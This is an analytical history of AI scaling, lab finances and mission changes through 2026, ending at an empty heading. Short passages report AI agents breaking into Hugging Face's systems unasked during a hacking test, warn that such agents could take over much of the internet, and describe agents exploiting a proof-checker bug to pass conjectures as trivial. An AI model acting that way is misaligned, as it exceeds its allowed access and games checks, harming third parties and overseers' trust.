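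Chinchilla came too late to influence PaLM's design. PaLM was trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter and was nearly four times as large as the new rule recommended for its compute. It still performed well enough to make scale look like the safe choice for a company with Google's resources. When its prompt included examples with written-out working, PaLM solved 58% of a set of primary-school word problems, slightly more than a version of GPT-3 that researchers had trained specially for them. DeepMind's doubts about how much scale helped with mathematics therefore needed qualifying, though the result also depended on the new prompting method. The work came from Google Brain, a separate research group that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023.

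### Gato and "The Game is Over"

In May 2022 DeepMind applied the approach behind language models to its older goal of building a general agent. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a single network that used the same parameters to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind's first Atari agent had needed a separate network for each game.

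The researchers turned all of Gato's training data into one kind of sequence. They cut images into small squares, represented button presses and joint movements as numbered tokens, and trained a transformer to predict the text and actions. At each step, Gato receives what the camera or game shows and predicts the next action, one token at a time. It usually starts with a recording of a successful attempt, which identifies the task.

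Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. The experts were mostly specialised programs trained by reinforcement learning, and Gato had learned by imitating recordings of them. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, but the programs it had copied were still better. Gato still depended on DeepMind's earlier approach, which had produced most of its training data.

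The network had only 1.2 billion parameters because it had to run fast enough to control a robot. Training took four days and, by the usual estimate, about 1% of GPT-3's compute. Reed and colleagues hypothesised that more data, compute and parameters could eventually produce an agent for any task. Nando de Freitas, one of the senior researchers, was much less cautious on Twitter, where he wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

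De Freitas was replying to an opinion piece in The Next Web, whose author had compared Gato to a console with 600 games on it. The writer saw Gato as a bundle of narrow skills, whereas a general intelligence could learn new tasks without prior training. The comparison is a little unfair because Gato uses one set of parameters for everything, but its success on hundreds of tasks from its training data can't show that it would cope with new ones. Marcus, also quoted there, objected that systems like Gato were unreliable and made mistakes so strange that he would take a child who made them to a neurologist.

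Marcus also noticed that de Freitas didn't think size alone was enough. In the same thread, de Freitas called for smarter memory, more efficient use of compute, more kinds of input and "INNOVATIVE DATA", and named specific lines of research to pursue. If scale includes all of that, the claim is much easier to defend, but a lab can no longer use it to decide whether to buy chips or hire researchers. The thread is better evidence of the mood among some DeepMind researchers than of the lab's policy.

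### Anthropic's case for building frontier models

Anthropic's founders believed in scaling from the start. Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. These included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on the scaling laws, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Dario Amodei has since said the group believed that models would keep improving with more compute, and that somebody would also have to make them safe because scale alone wouldn't.

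Anthropic concluded in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that a safety lab needs models close to the best in the world. It reasoned that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so researchers can't study them in small ones. Some proposed safety methods also work only with capable models. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue about a question so that a person can judge between them, and they must argue well enough to expose each other's mistakes. Models this capable cost a great deal, so a safety lab also needs investors and eventually customers.

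DeepMind's safety researchers had made part of this argument when they presented Gopher. Rae and colleagues called developing safe AI a central motivation for their work on language models, and gave debate as one reason to build highly capable ones. Their experiments offer some support. Larger models gave more toxic replies to toxic text, but when the prompt set up a polite conversation, toxicity no longer rose with size. They report that Anthropic's researchers had found the same effect of prompting in their own models. A lab with only tiny models might have missed this, but the rise in toxicity levelled off at around 7 billion parameters, a fortieth of Gopher's size. This result shows that safety researchers need fairly large models, though not necessarily the largest.

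Critics object that another frontier lab speeds up the race it worries about. It competes for chips, researchers and investment, and gives rivals one more reason to hurry. Any lab can also make the same argument, as OpenAI's founders did about Google in 2015. They trusted their own motives just as Anthropic's founders did.

Anthropic accepts that the danger is real, but argues that powerful AI will probably arrive whether or not Anthropic takes part, and that if careful researchers stay away from the frontier, only less careful ones will be there. It also says it tries not to push the frontier forward. It generally doesn't publish research that would make models more capable, and after training the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it.

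Anthropic gave up a chance to have the first popular chatbot when it held Claude back, but it remained in the race. According to Mallaby, OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT that November because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product.

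## Capital, competition and the labs' restated goals since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free chat version of the kind of model it was already selling to software developers. It was a much smaller technical advance than GPT-3, but analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people were using it two months later. Until then the labs had competed mainly for researchers. After ChatGPT, a better model could also win customers, and customers made it easier to attract investors.

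In the spring of 2019 an interviewer asked Sam Altman how OpenAI would make money, and he replied that he had no idea. He had made investors a "soft promise" that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. The journalist Brian Merchant recounts the exchange in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and says the audience laughed. By late 2024 OpenAI was reporting annualised revenue of $3.4 billion, and investors valued it at $157 billion.

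### Tanks on the lawn

In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest about $10 billion more in OpenAI, ten times its first investment. Merchant says the new investment included cloud computing as well as money, and that in return Microsoft got a ChatGPT-powered assistant for its own products.

Google responded to ChatGPT by declaring an internal "code red". It had years of experience with language models but hadn't released a comparable chatbot, partly because it feared public anxiety and bad press. That caution ended after consumers embraced ChatGPT, because Google then had much less reason to move slowly, as Mallaby explains in a passage quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*. Hassabis described the new mood to him five months later as "wartime", and said that Google's two rivals had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn".

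In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge. The merger concentrated Google's best researchers and a large share of its computing power on one line of models, later called Gemini. Hassabis, who had once hoped that a single careful team would build AGI without rivals, now ran one of several teams rushing to build it.

More competitors followed. In March 2023 Musk incorporated his own lab, xAI, then signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs after buying a large stake in a data company, Scale AI, and hiring its chief executive to run the new lab. He also offered individual researchers enormous pay packages, as labs still competed for talent while they competed for hardware.

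### The compute race in numbers

OpenAI and xAI didn't publish how much compute they used for their largest models, so the last two figures below are estimates by Epoch AI.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 65 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |

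Growing 1,600-fold in a little over five years is slightly more than fourfold a year. That matches the long-run rate in Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, so ChatGPT doesn't seem to have made the largest training runs grow faster. It kept them growing at the same rate even as each step cost far more than the last.

Training clusters also grew. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 chips in 2022, and in 2024 xAI opened Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis. By September 2026 people were measuring clusters by their electricity supply. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

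Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together invested over $400 billion of capital in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to invest about $725 billion that year, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times. This spending covers much more than training, including buildings, ordinary cloud services and the chips used to answer customers' questions, and the companies rent part of the capacity to other labs. The total therefore reflects how much these firms expect people to use AI, but can't be used to work out how much any of them is investing in the pursuit of AGI.

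OpenAI's spending plans were the most ambitious relative to its size. In November 2025 Altman wrote on X that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and annualised revenue of around $20 billion. The commitments averaged $175 billion a year, nearly nine times that revenue. In 2017 Sutskever had expected AGI to need less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

### The loop from revenue to compute

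A lab trains a model, sells access to it, and uses the income, and the prospect of more, to pay for a larger cluster on which it trains a better model. This cycle continues only if customers will pay for the improvement, and pay more than the model costs to run. The lab has to sign contracts for chips and electricity years before it knows whether they will.

Revenue has to grow very fast to keep up with spending on hardware, which Genewein and colleagues put at about 2.5-fold growth a year. Suppose a lab earns $4 billion a year and spends $8 billion, with investors providing the other $4 billion. If revenue grows as fast as spending, at 2.5-fold a year, then after two years the lab earns $25 billion, spends $50 billion and needs $25 billion a year from investors.

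This is why OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside capital even as their sales rose sharply. Google's lab can draw on advertising profits. By 2024 Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, and in December 2025 the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a stock market listing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

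In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" among the things OpenAI does that "look weird". He attributes this to a belief in "universal prosperity", which will require huge amounts of infrastructure. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI expects demand to catch up and doesn't want to be short of chips when it does.

Merchant argues, more cynically, that the idea of AGI was a way to raise money, because a technology that can do anything a person can makes an ordinary business plan seem unnecessary. He points out that investors needed something new when ChatGPT appeared, because interest rates had risen, technology firms were laying people off, and cryptocurrency and the metaverse had disappointed. This helps explain why so much money arrived so quickly, but it doesn't explain where the goal came from, since Altman had already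 set it out in private in 2015.

### AGI stops being a moment

After ChatGPT, OpenAI also changed how it described AGI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Altman argued for a gradual transition, in which society would get used to each system before the next one came. He also wrote that the leading labs might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models.

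In March 2025 OpenAI gave up the idea that AGI would arrive as a single breakthrough. It now saw AGI as a process of steady improvement and thought the safest approach was to learn from systems in use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. The article notes that this view "aligns well with their commercial strategy", since learning from systems in use means releasing products. OpenAI also said it had been too cautious in withholding GPT-2 in 2019 because it had thought of AGI as a sudden event. Miles Brundage, who used to lead its policy research, disagreed. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, so it was already following the gradual approach that it now claimed to have discovered later.

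The continuous view may well be more accurate, since loss falls smoothly with compute. But several of the labs' promises depended on AGI arriving at an identifiable time. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that had a good chance of building AGI within two years. Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI, and DeepMind's Ethics Board was to control AGI technology once someone decided that it existed. If AGI arrives gradually, it is unclear when these promises would take effect.

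OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, which was a clear test. In October 2025 they revised their contract to require an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

By then Altman was losing interest in the term AGI. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. That August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". In December OpenAI published *Ten years*, in which he predicted that the company was "almost certain" to build superintelligence within another decade. Zuckerberg had already put "superintelligence" in the name of his lab.

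The new goal is no better defined than the old one, but it justifies a larger budget, because a company can reach AGI by some definitions and still have all its most expensive work ahead of it. OpenAI still uses the older term in its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

### A new company and an old Charter

OpenAI also changed its legal form again because it needed capital. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional company, without caps on investors' profits. A year later, an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware let it do so. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the new company and still controls it. The new company is a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests other than its shareholders', but The Conversation points out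 that the company's board decides how to weigh them.

How much the nonprofit's control matters depends on who exercises it. In October 2026 the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, counted 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sat on the company's. The agreement required a second independent director within a year, and OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The report card concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent. The overlap leaves very few people in a position to object if the directors put profit first, though it doesn't prove that they do.

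OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The next filing, which became public in November 2025, dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The removal of "safely" attracted the most attention, and The Conversation treats it as a significant shift. It is weaker evidence of a shift than it looks, because the new sentence is nearly the same as the one that opens the 2018 Charter, and that sentence didn't include "safely" either. The removal of the phrase about financial return arguably reflected more accurately what had happened to the company.

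OpenAI hasn't formally withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website on 24 June 2026, including the promise to step aside for a careful rival. But Altman's *Our principles*, published two months earlier, sets out the five principles without mentioning the Charter or that promise. OpenAI (2026) says in its public policy agenda of 3 June that the five principles guide its work.

The fourth principle, resilience, comes closest to the old promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the Charter's promise, since it could apply well before AGI and to any kind of rival. It is also much less binding, because OpenAI now describes what it expects to happen, whereas in the Charter it said what it would do and gave a typical trigger. Altman also promises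 to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he doesn't explain what became of the promise to step aside.

DeepMind and Anthropic, like OpenAI, prefer missions that are hard to fail. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the three labs' statements. DeepMind set out to "solve intelligence", and its successor now aims "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A reader couldn't tell from these statements how large a training run a lab should start, or when it should stop.

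### Promises to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is some logic to this, because a lab that stops while others carry on may only lose its influence. But the change removes the promise when the race is closest and the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

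Pressure for a slowdown then came from inside the labs when employees of several of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. The same month, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake, but said the comparison wasn't perfect because the labs had no formal agreement to slow down. Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test all the leading models, and other lab heads had endorsed the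 idea.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay that took its title from the employees' letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And he feared that a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

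1. Each lab gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, although compliance would be hard to verify.

Amodei said that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Altman replied that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and supported giving evaluators access. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and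 security.

### What followed the September essay

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, carried out the first outside check of whether Anthropic was speeding up. It spent about 11 weeks from August to October examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the increase came from AI's own help. METR takes no payment from the labs, though they give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said that Anthropic had redacted a lot (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He defended the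 redactions by saying that the details could help other labs go faster, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller experiments continued.

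Six weeks is a small fraction of the extra year or two that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk. It also can't offset a doubling of a lab's speed. If a lab is working twice as fast as before, it can pause for six weeks and still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. This comparison is rough because METR measured only one kind of task.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, published on techtrenches.dev, points out that the delay is also hard to check, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October, in the risk section of its prospectus, that it had delayed a model by more than a month. The article takes this as evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement there could bring legal trouble, but also that it wasn't news. Anthropic released two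 new models on 9 November, so the delay hadn't yet kept it from releasing products. Its earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June appears to have set it back more. Amodei says this probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months.

Amodei wants a law to replace such voluntary steps. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for it: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits that stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. One of the limits would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait that exempts safety work.

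OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI would raise the limits as safety methods improved, and it suggested perplexity as one way to measure progress. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of the future, although Altman had called superintelligence almost certain eleven months earlier. The company had not stopped releasing products, and Zvi reports that it released two new models in November.

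Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their most capable internal models were unsafe to release, and that some were debating whether to train new ones. If they are right, the labs also have a financial problem, because they can't pay for their next computing clusters by selling models that are unsafe to release.

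### Abandoning the mission or serving it

Critics can argue that the labs have consistently kept the language of their missions while giving up the parts that would have required sacrifice. OpenAI removed its cap on profits when investors asked, left its promise to step aside out of its newer principles, and set up a board that shares members with the board it oversees. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause when its rivals were close.

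Amodei says a lab can't make AI safer without competing. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that the strategy works better for the company in the lead. But he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Altman and Brockman give a different reason to compete, which is that it helps prevent a concentration of power.

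Some evidence supports Amodei's mechanism. OpenAI endorsed independent evaluators within days of Anthropic's commitment to them, and a White House accord with the leading companies later that month recommended similar steps. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than a delay, so these examples don't show that a rival would copy a step that made it give up a lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

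Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disputes that competing is the only option. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international agreement, and resume only if that failed. The reviewer of Mallaby's book is also unconvinced that the race was inevitable, and suspects that China is partly an excuse for a contest that Altman and Musk started for other reasons. None of the three can show whether China would agree to a deal.

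The second reading explains why a lab with good intentions would raise so much money, without assuming that anyone lied in 2015 or 2018. It does less to explain why anyone should rely on the lab's promises afterwards. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence AGI, and staying there required capital. By 2024 investors were asking OpenAI to remove one of the limits it had set on them, which it did.

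## Whether scale is enough: the dispute since 2024

In November 2024 several reports suggested that larger training runs were no longer improving models as much as the labs had hoped. OpenAI had finished the first round of training on a very large model called Orion. According to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, people who knew the project said Orion improved on OpenAI's existing models less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. Google's next version of Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus, which beat its predecessor, but by less than expected for its size and cost.

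Sutskever, who had argued for bigger clusters at OpenAI since 2017, made a similar point when he told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, as Hu and Tong reported in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (2024). He had left OpenAI that May and co-founded another lab, Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

### Small gains and scarce text

Bloomberg called this diminishing returns, but the scaling laws had always predicted small gains from large increases in compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* calls Kaplan and colleagues' graphs deceptive because they seem to show error falling steadily without large increases in compute. Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, argues that the phrase should mean results worse than the known power laws predict. Neither news story gave Orion's loss, so neither could show that its results were worse than predicted. Even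 if a model performed exactly as the laws predicted, a lab could still be disappointed with the improvement it got for its money.

Amodei called the term "scaling laws" a misnomer because they are "empirical regularities" rather than laws of the universe. He said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain.

The shortage of text was a more definite problem. Under Chinchilla's rule, training a model with GPT-4's estimated compute requires about 8 trillion tokens, and training one with 100 times as much compute requires about 80 trillion. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Two people told Bloomberg that Orion's weakness at coding came partly from a lack of code to train on. Companies were paying people with graduate degrees to produce specialised data, which is slower and more expensive than collecting web pages.

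So the labs looked for other ways to use compute, and "scaling" came to cover reinforcement learning and inference as well as pretraining. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips and stood to benefit, announced "a second scaling law" for inference.

### How reasoning models work

OpenAI released a preview of its first *reasoning model*, o1, in September 2024. Before it answers, o1 writes a long series of intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*. The network makes another pass through its layers for each token, so a longer chain means more computation on the problem. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning taught the model to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one wasn't working.

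OpenAI kept the details to itself. Sutskever described the basic method, which he thinks o1 used, to Patel in November 2025:

1. The training program gives the model a problem.
2. The model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps and produces a solution.
3. The program grades the solution and uses that one grade as the training signal for every step.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025 with its model R1. In one version, a language model learned from little more than automatic checks of its final answers. Its accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 16% to 71%.

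OpenAI also tested o1 on AIME, which has 15 problems.

| Model and method | Average number of problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 1.8 |
| o1, one answer | 11.1 |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 12.5 |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers, as ranked by a scoring program | 13.9 |

Most of the gain came from the new training and the longer chain of thought. Beyond that, generating 1,000 answers to each problem instead of one solved fewer than three more problems. OpenAI's charts show accuracy rising steadily with both training compute and inference compute, but they plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute again.

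A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* warns that the two charts probably cover very different amounts of compute. A company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model because it pays only once, but it pays for inference with every question. Inference can get expensive. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs tests of general reasoning, reported that OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, solved 76% of its puzzles, and 88% when using 172 times as much compute.

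Reasoning models also depend on answers that a program can grade. People who compared o1-preview with GPT-4o strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics and coding, but not for some writing tasks. Long tasks are a problem too, because the model learns nothing until it has produced a solution. Sutskever expects labs to fix this with a *value function*, which estimates how well the model is doing during the task, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong.

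A faulty grader can cause worse trouble. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and others quickly copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. More compute would only have helped the cheating agents find such bugs faster.

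### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's and tests whether it improved as much as that increase would predict. The test extends the trend in benchmark scores across eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. Meta's methods probably changed little in that time, so differences between the models should mostly reflect compute. GPT-4.5 matched or slightly beat the scores forecast from this trend. The test is rough because it applies one company's trend to another company's model, but it is evidence against the idea that pretraining had stopped working.

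GPT-4.5 was still a commercial failure. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI charged 15 times as much for the model's input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and ten times as much for its output tokens. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model, which would have been "a big disaster". OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers that July, less than five months after launch.

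GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke OpenAI's pattern of raising training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less than its immediate predecessor, though it did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch AI explains this by the cost of improving a model. Labs had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for *post-training*, the stages that follow it. If a lab spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling the post-training budget adds only 2% to the total. Epoch AI thinks that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. It estimates that those methods let a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the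 estimate comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while rivals were gaining customers. Epoch AI also expected the trade-off to be short-lived. If post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, as one estimate suggests, it would match pretraining compute in eight months. Tripling it after that would roughly double total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The forecast is hard to check because OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute.

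The two models together show that a better method can beat a tenfold increase in scale, at least for a while, but not that OpenAI needed less compute overall. Epoch AI's compute figures for the models count only the final training run. It estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or customers. Sutskever had wanted big clusters for a similar purpose in 2017, when he thought they would help researchers find the missing ideas.

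Some people in Washington took GPT-5's launch as a sign that AI wouldn't improve much more, according to *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment*. GPT-5 was a strange basis for that conclusion, since OpenAI had apparently not tried to scale up the model's final training run.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

By November 2025 Sutskever had nearly returned to the position he held in 2016. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", though a year earlier he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling. He thinks companies liked pretraining because it was a low-risk way to invest. But the supply of training text is finite, and he doubts that making everything 100 times bigger would transform what AI can do.

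Sutskever's main reason is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone grading each attempt. Evolution might explain that, because our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement for millions of years, but it can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming from so few examples, since neither existed until recently. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, which machines could copy. He says he has ideas about it but can't discuss them.

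He also argues that finding such an idea doesn't require the largest computing cluster. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that people accepted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and asked how SSI would recognise the next such idea. Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion, and that its rivals spend much of their far larger budgets on serving customers and building products. AlexNet and the transformer support his claim that a lab can find new ideas without the largest cluster, but they don't settle Patel's question of how it would know which ideas are good.

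### Hooker, LeCun and the AAAI survey

Sara Hooker, who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, objects to treating size as a measure of progress. In the earlier *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), she asked whether bigger is always better, and in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found a systematic trend of small models outperforming larger ones in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. Hooker also stresses that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss.

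Her examples show that parameter counts are a poor guide to quality, but a model with fewer parameters can still be trained with more compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 for each parameter. By the usual estimate, that took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's total. The success of small models therefore comes partly from using compute to train on more text instead of adding parameters. Better methods and data clearly mattered as well, since Llama-3 8B used only about a fifth as much compute as Falcon 180B.

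Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, goes further than Sutskever or Hooker. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from text. He wants systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world and use those predictions to plan.

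LeCun has also argued that errors must build up in any model that writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of going wrong, and no later token can repair the damage, then

**chance that an answer of n tokens is right = (1 − e)ⁿ**

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. This argument largely fails for reasoning models, which get more accurate by writing very long chains of thought because they can go back and correct mistakes. His point about the physical world doesn't depend on the formula, and success at mathematics and programming is little evidence against it.

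Many researchers shared the sceptics' doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. Of those asked, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The respondents had volunteered, so they may not represent the field. They may also have disagreed about what counts as a current approach, since o1 was only a few months old. Someone who expected reinforcement learning to provide what current systems lacked could have given either answer.

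Genewein and colleagues are far more optimistic about AI progress, but they accept a similar point. They write that there is "relatively broad consensus" that pretraining, fine-tuning and inference scaling in their present form won't reach human-level AGI. They expect researchers to add what is missing, such as the ability to keep learning after training.

Several of the doubters have started companies:

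- SSI is looking for an alternative to scaling up pretraining.
- LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds models of how the world behaves.
- Hooker co-founded Adaption Labs to work on systems that adapt efficiently to new tasks.
- David Silver, of AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to develop agents that learn from experience.
- François Chollet, who designed ARC Prize's tests, co-founded Ndea to combine deep learning with programs that write other programs.

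Like Altman and Amodei, they now have investors who want them to be right. Their bets also don't rule out heavy spending on compute once one of them works.

### The results of 2026

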